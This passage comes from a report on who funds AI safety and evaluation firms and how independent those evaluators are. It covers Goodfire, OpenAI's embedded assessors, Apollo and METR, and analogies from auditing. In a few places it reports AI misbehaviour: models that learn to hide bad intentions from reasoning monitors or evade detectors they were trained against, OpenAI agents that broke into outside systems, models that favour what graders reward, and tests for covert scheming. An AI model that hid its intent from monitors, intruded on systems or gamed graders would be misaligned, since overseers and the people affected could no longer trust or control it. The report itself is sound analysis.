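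| Deal | Is the product still sold? | Is open code maintained? | Do rivals still use it? | Have the staff stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Promptfoo | Existing customers keep their service; the technology is moving into Frontier | Yes, with new releases under the same licence | The tool still supports rivals' models; some customers may switch to a neutral supplier | The team of 23 joined OpenAI; no figures since |
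| Meta and Scale AI | Yes | Its main business is a service, not open code | Google and OpenAI moved away; xAI reportedly paused work | The chief executive left for Meta; Scale laid off 14% of its staff |
| OpenAI and Context.ai | No | The main product was a hosted service | No, the product closed | The team joined OpenAI; no later figures |
| Anthropic and Humanloop | No | The main product was a hosted service | No, the product closed | The founders and much of the team joined Anthropic; no later figures |
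| OpenAI and Neptune | No, OpenAI kept it for its own use | The main product was a commercial service | No, outside customers lost access | The team agreed to join OpenAI; no later figures |
| Security companies and AI testing firms | Yes, usually as part of a larger platform | Varies by firm | Yes, the owners sell to users of any model | No comparable figures |

Staff retention is the outcome outsiders know least about, because companies announce arrivals but rarely departures. If Promptfoo's staff behaved like the acquired workers in Kim's study, seven or eight of the 23 would leave by March 2027, compared with about three if OpenAI had hired them individually. The effect on the open-source project would depend mostly on whether Webster and D'Angelo were among those who left.

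## What happened to Goodfire after Anthropic invested?

Since Anthropic bought shares in April 2025, Goodfire has raised another $150 million, reportedly turned down an acquisition offer from OpenAI, and agreed to have its researchers work inside OpenAI. It remains independent, and Anthropic probably owns less than 1% of it. More is publicly known about Goodfire than about any other small firm that has taken investment from a large AI developer.

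### What Anthropic paid for

Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in August 2024 and $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic supplied $1 million of the April round, or 2%, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which was summarising a report by The Information.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the promise of mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, as the reason for the investment. A network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a set of many thousands, and researchers can often match a feature to an idea, such as a city or a polite tone. They can then see which features are active when the model answers, or strengthen one and watch how the answer changes. Goodfire's staff includes pioneers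 of this method.

Goodfire could probably have found Anthropic's $1 million elsewhere, since other investors were supplying the remaining $49 million, but Anthropic's name would have been harder to replace. Menlo Ventures called Anthropic's participation "a show of conviction", and Goodfire's *Customer Stories* listed Anthropic third among the backers who had put in $59 million. Customers would be unlikely to guess from the list that Anthropic had supplied less than 2% of that money. The board seat went to Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo.

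### A new round and a new emphasis

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital, which had taken part in the 2025 round, led this one. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) understates the sum in its headline, but it lists existing and new investors separately, and Anthropic is in neither group. The list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have taken part without Goodfire naming it.

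If Anthropic owned 0.5% of Goodfire before the round, it would have had to buy 0.5% of the new shares to keep that percentage. Those shares would have cost $750,000, a small amount for Anthropic, so cost is unlikely to be the reason if it stayed out. It may have had no right to buy more, or it may already have had what it wanted from the investment.

Goodfire also changed its emphasis that month. In 2025 its main product was a platform for looking inside existing models and adjusting them. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire announced that it was putting more effort into how models are trained, and invited organisations that wanted "custom, interpretable, frontier models" to get in touch. Its main example was an experiment that halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements it makes up) by using interpretability tools to guide training.

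Some people who work on AI safety think this kind of training could ruin the tools it depends on, and critics call it "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a detector flags 100 deceptive answers in a test, but only five after the developer trains the model to avoid setting it off. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses, and the count would be five either way. Similarly, OpenAI found that a model penalised for bad intentions in its written reasoning learned to hide them.

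Goodfire's co-founders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, answered this criticism in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They acknowledged that the methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet. They also argued that AI is improving too quickly for researchers to rule out any route to controlling it, and that the risk depends on the details of the method. One of Goodfire's proposals is to split each training update into parts that correspond to recognisable concepts and apply only the wanted parts. Some critics accept that this differs from simply penalising bad thoughts but don't know whether the difference is enough.

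The criticism bears on investment because a detector that stops working harms everyone who uses it, including people who never paid Goodfire. There is no sign that Anthropic pushed the firm in this direction. Goodfire comes closer to competing with Anthropic by helping to build models than by only explaining them, so Anthropic had some commercial reason to prefer the old plan.

### OpenAI's offer

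In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had broken into computer systems inside and outside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during this period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. ITHome's summary adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The talks ended without an agreement to sell. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

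According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic. Buying Goodfire would have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI, so the offer resembled an acqui-hire, though OpenAI also wanted the technology for its investigations.

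Goodfire's leaders reportedly thought the firm would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. That bet could make sense even if success was unlikely. If Goodfire had a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $20 billion, and would otherwise fall back to its February value of $1.25 billion, its expected value would be $5 billion, the same as the offer. Anyone who thought the odds were better than that, and cared only about expected value, should have refused to sell.

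Scale AI's experience supports the leaders' reasoning, since its largest customers left after Meta bought 49% of it. Anthropic and Google would have had even less reason to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine their unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, tells readers to draw their own conclusions about the motives of a firm that refused because it expected to be worth more. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may also have considered its public purpose, but the reported reason was financial.

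### What Anthropic's shares would have fetched

The value of Anthropic's stake depends on Goodfire's valuation in April 2025. The companies didn't include that figure in their announcements, so the calculations below assume a valuation.

If Goodfire was worth $200 million after the 2025 round, Anthropic's $1 million bought 0.5% of the company. In February 2026, new investors paid $150 million for shares at a $1.25 billion valuation. If that valuation includes the new money, they bought 12% of the company and reduced existing stakes by the same proportion. Anthropic's stake would then have fallen to 0.44%, assuming it bought no more shares. If Goodfire had sold for $5 billion, that stake would have been worth $22 million.

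| Assumed value after the 2025 round | Anthropic's stake in April 2025 | Stake after February 2026 | Worth at $1.25 billion | Worth at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.67% | 0.59% | $7.3 million | $29.3 million |
| $200 million | 0.50% | 0.44% | $5.5 million | $22.0 million |
| $300 million | 0.33% | 0.29% | $3.7 million | $14.7 million |

These figures leave out shares that Goodfire has issued to new staff, which would reduce the stake a little, and any rights of some investors to be paid before others. If the $1.25 billion didn't include the new money, investors bought 10.7% of the firm in the February round, and the middle figure in the last column would rise only to $22.3 million.

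A return of 22 times the original investment would be excellent for most venture funds, but $22 million is very little money for Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its last big private round, about 44,000 times that amount, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Its stock market listing in November then valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). WGCU also reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and at that rate Anthropic takes in $22 million in about six hours.

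The stake would not have given Anthropic much say over the sale either. A drag-along clause could even have obliged Anthropic to vote for selling Goodfire to its main rival. Menlo, with its board seat and larger holding, was in a much better position to object. But Menlo also has a great deal of money in Anthropic, so its interests would have conflicted. The sale would have brought it a large profit on Goodfire while strengthening a competitor of Anthropic.

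### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI did not buy Goodfire, but on 16 November 2026, the day The Information published its story, it announced agreements for staff from Goodfire and three other outside organisations to work within OpenAI. The other three are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a research organisation that will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to examine OpenAI's models during training. They will have access to signals from inside the models, watch for known risks and unexpected behaviour, and help OpenAI's staff find the causes. ITHome calls this "model forensics". A developer that finds a problem during training can correct it relatively easily, before the finished model reaches employees or customers.

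Developers need this kind of help more than they did in 2025, because reading what a model writes has become a less reliable way to check on it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the problem from Anthropic's perspective. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only what they write could miss a bad intention. Examining a model's internal activity might reveal what the text leaves out.

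OpenAI's own researchers will be the first to read Goodfire's findings. In its announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI calls them the "primary audience" and expects them to use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz comments that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

His description fits. An auditor checks a company's claims and reports to people outside it, while a contractor helps the company do its job better. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI calls for two public reports on its methods and conclusions. Goodfire's main task is debugging, and the people who can fix a bug should hear about it first. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability.

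It is harder to justify calling the work an assessment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented all four agreements as support for its promise, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent judgement of those controls. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, made a related complaint about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said he wanted auditors with the access of employees rather than people "hired to do a specific job".

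The work also raises a milder form of the worry about training against a detector. Nobody has announced that OpenAI will train its models directly on Goodfire's signals. But if OpenAI's researchers keep changing the training until Goodfire's tools stop flagging problems, they may select models whose problems the tools miss. They could reduce this risk by reserving some detectors for a final check.

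### Who has benefited so far?

The evidence on customers supports the spillover reading. Anthropic's main rival has given Goodfire access to some of its most sensitive systems, even though Anthropic is a shareholder. Goodfire also lists Microsoft among its partners. Google reacted in the opposite way when Meta bought a much larger stake in Scale, so a rival's willingness to share secrets seems to depend on the size of the stake and on who runs the firm afterwards.

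Goodfire has also studied how training changes a model's behaviour, according to Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models along with the data and code behind them. Ai2 says Goodfire used these open materials to predict some changes before a full training run, trace a loss of safety back to individual training examples, and test ways to reduce it. Researchers can check work like this in a way they can't check work on a private OpenAI model. How much the wider field gains from the OpenAI project will depend on what Goodfire publishes about it.

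Staff have mostly moved from large AI developers to Goodfire, which doesn't fit the absorption reading. McGrath left Google DeepMind, where he had helped found the interpretability team, and Cammarata had worked at OpenAI. No announcement or news report describes a group of Goodfire's researchers leaving for Anthropic, although individual departures often go unreported. OpenAI, which had no known stake in Goodfire, tried to take over the whole team. Anthropic's minority stake did not lead to a purchase by Anthropic or prevent an offer from another company.

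Anthropic may still have absorbed ideas from Goodfire. Lindsey reports that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from a long-term effort to understand models completely, and towards catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding its causes. OpenAI wants much the same from Goodfire. But Anthropic's own models had caused security incidents that needed explaining, which would have pushed its team this way anyway, and Anthropic was doing interpretability research before Goodfire existed. Stronger evidence would be Anthropic using a particular method after Goodfire had developed it but before Goodfire published it.

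What Anthropic could have learned through its investment depends partly on a contract that outsiders can't see. If Anthropic receives Goodfire's accounts and plans, it may have learned about the firm's customers and unfinished research, and might now learn something about Goodfire's work for OpenAI. If Goodfire treats Anthropic as a competitor, as the standard American contract template would allow, Anthropic may receive very little. OpenAI presumably asked about this before giving Goodfire access.

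It is also unclear how different Goodfire would have been without Anthropic. The $1 million can't have mattered much in a $50 million round. Anthropic's name may have helped attract customers and later investors, but Goodfire already had well-known researchers and the backing of Lightspeed and Menlo. Gray Swan and Alice raised large sums with no AI developer among their named investors. If Anthropic did make a difference, it was probably in 2024, when the Anthology Fund gave Menlo a reason to look for start-ups like Goodfire. Menlo then led the next round, although it might have found Goodfire anyway.

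## Can a firm part-owned by a developer judge AI models fairly?

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire matters fairly little inside OpenAI, because Goodfire's main job there is to help fix OpenAI's models. The stake would matter much more if an insurer or regulator had to rely on Goodfire's word that those models were safe, or wanted it to say whether Anthropic's models were safer than OpenAI's.

### Tools, advice and verdicts

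Customers who buy a testing tool run it themselves, so they don't have to trust its owner's judgement. A company that suspects OpenAI of tilting Promptfoo's tests in favour of its own models can read the code or write new tests. OpenAI could still influence the results less visibly, for instance by being slow to add a type of attack that its models handle badly, but competent users could add it themselves.

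A developer that gets private advice from a firm wants the truth, even if it owns part of the firm, because it bears the consequences of any mistakes. The problem arises when the firm advises one of its investor's rivals, as Google's withdrawal from Scale AI suggests.

A developer's stake in an evaluator matters most when the evaluator publishes verdicts on AI models, because the customers, journalists and regulators who read them can't repeat the work. These readers want an accurate report, but the developer wants a favourable one, so an evaluator it partly owns has a reason to go easy on its models and to be harsh about its competitors'.

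Some firms build safety tools, do joint research with AI developers, and evaluate those developers' models. Apollo Research is building a monitoring tool called Watcher and also evaluates models inside the companies that make them, according to its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's models might scheme, so it may have to judge the results of methods it helped test.

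Accountants have faced this problem too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

A small shareholding may influence an evaluator less than a large contract does. Suppose a testing firm has revenue of $20 million a year, and a developer owns 2% of its shares and buys $5 million of its work. The developer's shares don't let it dismiss anyone or change a report, but it can cut the firm's revenue by a quarter by not renewing its contract.

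Founders may also hope that the developer will buy them out. If they own half of the firm and see a one-in-twenty chance of selling it to the developer for $500 million, their expected gain is $12.5 million, and a harsh report could reduce that chance. They would have the same hope if the developer owned no shares yet. Non-profits such as METR can't be sold in this way, which removes one temptation to soften their reports.

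### How Moody's rated its shareholders' investments

Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators favour their shareholders. The closest evidence comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) examines Moody's, which became a separate listed company in 2000. Over the next decade, its two large, stable shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held more than a fifth of its shares for much of that time. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

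Skilled investors tend to pick sound companies, which would earn good ratings from any agency. To allow for this, Kedia and colleagues compared Moody's ratings with those that its main competitor, Standard & Poor's, gave to the same companies, since a safer company should get better ratings from both. Relative to Standard & Poor's, Moody's was more generous to companies in which its two large shareholders had important investments.

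The shareholders didn't have to give any orders for this to happen, because analysts and managers can work out what a large shareholder would like. Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire at the time, told a US commission of inquiry in 2010 that he had never visited Moody's offices.

An AI developer that owns part of an evaluator has a more direct interest than Berkshire had, because the evaluator would be judging the developer's own product. But developers' known stakes in safety firms are mostly much smaller, and a shareholder with 1% may not influence anyone. The bias would also be hard to detect in AI evaluations. Kedia and colleagues could find it only because two agencies had graded the same companies on similar scales for ten years, whereas AI evaluators rarely publish comparable verdicts on the same model.

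### Who hires the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The experiment tested what happens when the company under inspection no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid all the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians measured a sample of the factories again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

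Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut it most.

The new rules changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the threat of a second measurement. It does show that auditors who had been giving false readings could give accurate ones once their incentives changed.

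The factories in Gujarat owned no shares in their auditors, but their power to choose the auditors was enough to distort the results. A developer that selects and pays its evaluator and reads the report first has much the same power, even if it owns no part of the firm.

Some parts of the Gujarat scheme would transfer to AI more easily than others. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests at modest cost. Random assignment would be harder because evaluators specialise, and it would make little sense to send a team that studies deception to assess biological risks. Even if a fund paid the evaluators, developers would still control access to their models, and factory inspectors need much less of this kind of access.

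### The rules proposed for AI

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering access, independence from the developer and openness about the terms. Shared conditions can help a small firm negotiate, because a developer can't easily find an evaluator with looser terms if the others insist on the same conditions.

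Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would standardise their contracts, so that developers couldn't shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would face a cooling-off period. Auditors would set their own criteria instead of just confirming the developer's. The proposals also include an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created to supervise accountants after Enron. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped to write the proposals, so they partly describe how evaluators would like their clients to treat them.

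If disclosure were the only requirement, a part-owned firm could keep judging its investor's models as long as readers knew about the stake. Disclosure helps only if readers can act on it, for example by consulting a second evaluator.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a more thorough separation between those who pay and those who evaluate. An independent verification organisation is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Evaluators now mostly work when a developer invites or pays them, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the developer controls the terms in both cases. They want funds to be collected and then distributed to qualified evaluators, which resembles the central fund in Gujarat. They also warn that embedded assessors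 working on developers' terms will make narrow evaluations seem normal.

Evaluators have quite different policies on taking developers' money. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm generally asks for fair market pay from the organisations it works for. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it also refuses grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

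The reasoning seems to be that a fee pays for a defined piece of work, while a gift or an investment buys goodwill. Under this policy, a developer whose models Apollo tests couldn't take a stake in Apollo like the one Anthropic has in Goodfire. But the published rules don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one client. A firm that earned half its revenue from OpenAI could follow all of them and still fear losing OpenAI as a client.

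METR refuses all money from AI companies. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, doesn't sell audits. When it launched in January 2026, it said its donors included current and former staff of leading developers, but no executives. These gifts don't come from the companies, but many such employees own shares whose value depends on how the public sees their employer.

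### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them. No public record shows OpenAI as a shareholder in any of the four organisations it chose in November.

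| Assessor | Task | Limits | Money and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only | Normally charges market rates; refuses investment from organisations it evaluates |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring to follow | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Takes no money from AI companies |
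| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks | Approved models, documents and researchers | Non-profit |
| Goodfire | Watching training runs and finding the causes of problems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Anthropic is a small shareholder |

Apollo's usual policy suggests that OpenAI is paying for its work, while METR's policy rules out a fee, so the programme probably includes both paid and unpaid assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, a way to settle disputes, and a period for OpenAI to respond before publication. Cooling-off rules are useful, but the field is small and many of the best-qualified assessors have worked for a developer, so each one who has to wait leaves a team short of an expert.

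In computer security, developers normally get time to fix a flaw before it is published, because publishing it too early would help attackers. The delay also lets a developer announce the repair along with the problem, but if it is long, customers may use a flawed model for months without knowing.

Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, is most detailed on publication. Apollo will write one report on whether training rewards subversion (a model's covert resistance to its developers) and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

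Apollo faces stricter limits on publishing what it learns from conversations. For example, if an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

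These terms look somewhat better than those of an earlier investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated. According to METR (2026), OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on wording to describe the cuts, and the researchers stated at the top whether they thought anything important was missing.

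### The dispute over access

Critics of the programme have mostly complained about limits on what the assessors can see and whom they can talk to. OpenAI picks the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable.

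Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, and that terms vary by assessor. It argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what the investigators examine. It reports that the researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

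Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody outside OpenAI has access to its internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. An unplanned conversation may be the only way for assessors to discover a problem they didn't know to ask about. Korbak, the safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

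OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts and monitors,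 and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers.) Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

Both descriptions could be accurate, since the largest reinforcement learning run is one part of one model's training. That run is a sensible place to start, because Apollo and OpenAI have found that models can come to favour what their graders reward over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. But Apollo agreed to test the claim that training did not encourage subversion, and a model can develop bad behaviour at other stages too. A clean result from one stage of one model would leave most of that claim untested. OpenAI's announcement had also promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the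 plural, for the first part of the work.

Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Readers may find an inconclusive report frustrating, but an evaluator is more useful if it feels free to write one than if it has to choose between pass and fail.

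Meinke's complaint is some evidence of independence, because he criticised a client in public while his team still needed its cooperation. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work, and OpenAI had no shares in Apollo and no director on its board. We can't tell whether a firm part-owned by OpenAI would have spoken up. So far, OpenAI's control over access has limited its assessors more than share ownership has.

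### FrontierMath and private benchmarks

OpenAI's secret funding of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mattered most when OpenAI announced its own results on the benchmark. It first showed its o3 model in December 2024 and reported a score of just over 25%, when other models had solved less than 2% of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, later apologised for the secrecy. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems it could see, but the agreement was only verbal, according to Fortune (2025).

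Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch and OpenAI used different sets of problems and amounts of computing, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. But Epoch was willing to publish an awkward result about its funder.

Private owners of benchmarks can favour large developers even when those developers haven't paid for the questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it launched Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish.

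Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good versions have a typical random error of 10 points, the highest scorer will look about 20 points better than it is. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis. Several of the critics also had a conflict of interest, because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose own models appear in the ranking.

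A ban on shareholdings would not have prevented either problem. Epoch needed a contract that let it name its funder from the start, and Chatbot Arena needed to publish every score, or at least set the same limit on private tests for everyone.

### Can evaluators afford to refuse developers' money?

Some people in the field argue that strict rules would leave the public with independent but underqualified evaluators, because specialists are scarce and developers also want to hire them. Apollo defends charging for its work on these grounds. It wants evaluation to become like other established industries, where companies pay professionals a fair price.

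METR is the best evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since it appears to have had more staff than Apollo in January 2026 without charging developers. But METR may be hard to copy, because it is one of the best-known organisations in the field and a new evaluator couldn't count on raising as much in donations. Donors also have their own interests, and some of their money comes from people who became rich through AI companies.

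Besides taking developers' money directly or refusing it, evaluators could be paid through an arrangement like the one in Gujarat, where inspectors' fees no longer came directly from the factories they inspected. For example, six developers could each pay $20 million a year into a fund, and an independent board could choose the evaluators. At $500,000 a person for salary, computing and overheads, the $120 million would pay for 240 people, roughly as many as the whole field may have now. The fund would still be smaller than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone would spend under its plan with Accenture.

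Developers would still have reasons to resist, since a company that stayed out of the fund would save $20 million and might face less scrutiny than its rivals. Voluntary contributions could therefore stop. If the companies appointed the board, they could direct the money to friendly evaluators. A law could deal with both problems, but it would take time to pass.

An evaluator loses much less by refusing a developer's investment than by refusing its fees. Gray Swan, Alice and Apollo all found other investors, so a rule against developers owning part of an evaluator would leave very few skilled people without pay.

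### New demand for auditors

Demand for outside evaluators is about to rise. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI cited when it announced its embedded assessments. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

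The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. Without shared standards, auditors may have to negotiate the scope of their first contracts, which gives the companies more say over it. If Apollo's pilot runs for four months from the November announcement, it will end in March 2027, after both deadlines. A company that needs a signed contract by the end of December will also find it easier to hire a large consultancy than a team of twenty researchers who already have work.

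State laws will add to the demand. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California has created an official designation for verification organisations but doesn't require anyone to use them. A bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months.

Apollo's pilot assessment takes six people four months. At that rate, assessing all six companies in the Accord twice a year would occupy 24 people full-time. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harm. Covering all four at the same rate would take 96 people. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so it could supply that many only if a large share of them gave up other work.

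More demand should make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, because a firm with six possible clients can lose one and stay in business. Some of the new rules may also make a developer's investment risky to accept. California's designation requires evaluators to show their independence, and a bill in Ohio would license only organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry. Regulators haven't settled how much ownership would disqualify a firm, but a testing firm that sells shares to a developer now could be shut out of the work these laws create.

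## How can funding patterns in AI safety tooling be assessed?

Regulators and customers who want evaluators to be independent of the AI industry need to know how much developer money safety firms have taken. Anyone can estimate this roughly in a spreadsheet by listing the firms, looking up their funding rounds and calculating a few measures. The hardest part is choosing which firms to include. Published totals for money raised by "AI safety" companies range from under $1 billion to almost $137 billion, mainly because they cover different companies.

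### Deciding which firms count

The largest funding total comes from NeuronFeed's *Best AI Safety Tools* (2026), an online directory that tracks 22 start-ups. It includes Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which together raised more than half of that total. Both companies build AI models, so the total can't be used to measure investment in the firms that test them.

New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* gives a more careful count of $817 million raised in 33 deals between January 2025 and March 2026. New Market Pitch, which sells market research to founders and investors, includes products that measure, reduce or govern the risks of AI systems. It excludes general cybersecurity and compliance software unless the product deals specifically with AI. This boundary is reasonable, but many firms are close to it.

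For enterprise security firms, a useful test is whether customers would still need the product if their AI models always behaved as intended. Aurascape shows a company which AI services its employees use. The company would still need this information, because an employee can paste a confidential file into a chatbot that works as intended. Straiker attacks its customers' AI applications to find weaknesses and blocks threats as they happen, and much of its value comes from models being vulnerable to manipulation. On this test, Straiker counts as safety tooling and Aurascape doesn't.

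Compliance software should count as AI safety tooling if it produces new evidence about how a model behaves. Modulos, for example, automates compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. A product like this is closer to accounting software than to testing if it only files test results that someone else produced.

Benchmark firms are harder to classify, because a benchmark can measure danger, quality or popularity. LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, mostly measures which answers people prefer. Its $150 million round makes up 72% of the $207 million in funding that New Market Pitch counts for evaluation and red-teaming. The other eight firms in that category raised $57 million in total, an average of about $7 million.

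The same inclusion rule also has to apply to every firm. New Market Pitch includes GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes, but not Adaptive Security, which defends companies against them and raised $136 million in 2025. It also leaves out Goodfire and Irregular, although its definition covers both interpretability and testing.

| Firms included | Total raised, January 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
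| Evaluation and red-teaming firms, without LMArena | $57 million |
| Evaluation and red-teaming firms, with LMArena | $207 million |
| All 33 deals on the New Market Pitch list | $817 million |
| The full list plus Goodfire and Irregular | $1,097 million |
| All of the above plus Adaptive Security | $1,233 million |

The widest funding total is more than 20 times the narrowest, so it is best to calculate every figure for two lists of firms. The narrow list covers firms that test, explain, monitor or restrain AI models, and the wide list adds firms that protect against the misuse of AI. Of the six firms that developers or their funds are known to have backed, only Goodfire clearly belongs on the narrow list.

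### Finding the deals

Company announcements are the easiest source of funding data, but they rarely state how much each investor contributed. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire became public through a news report. Firms that raise very little, or are about to fail, often announce nothing.

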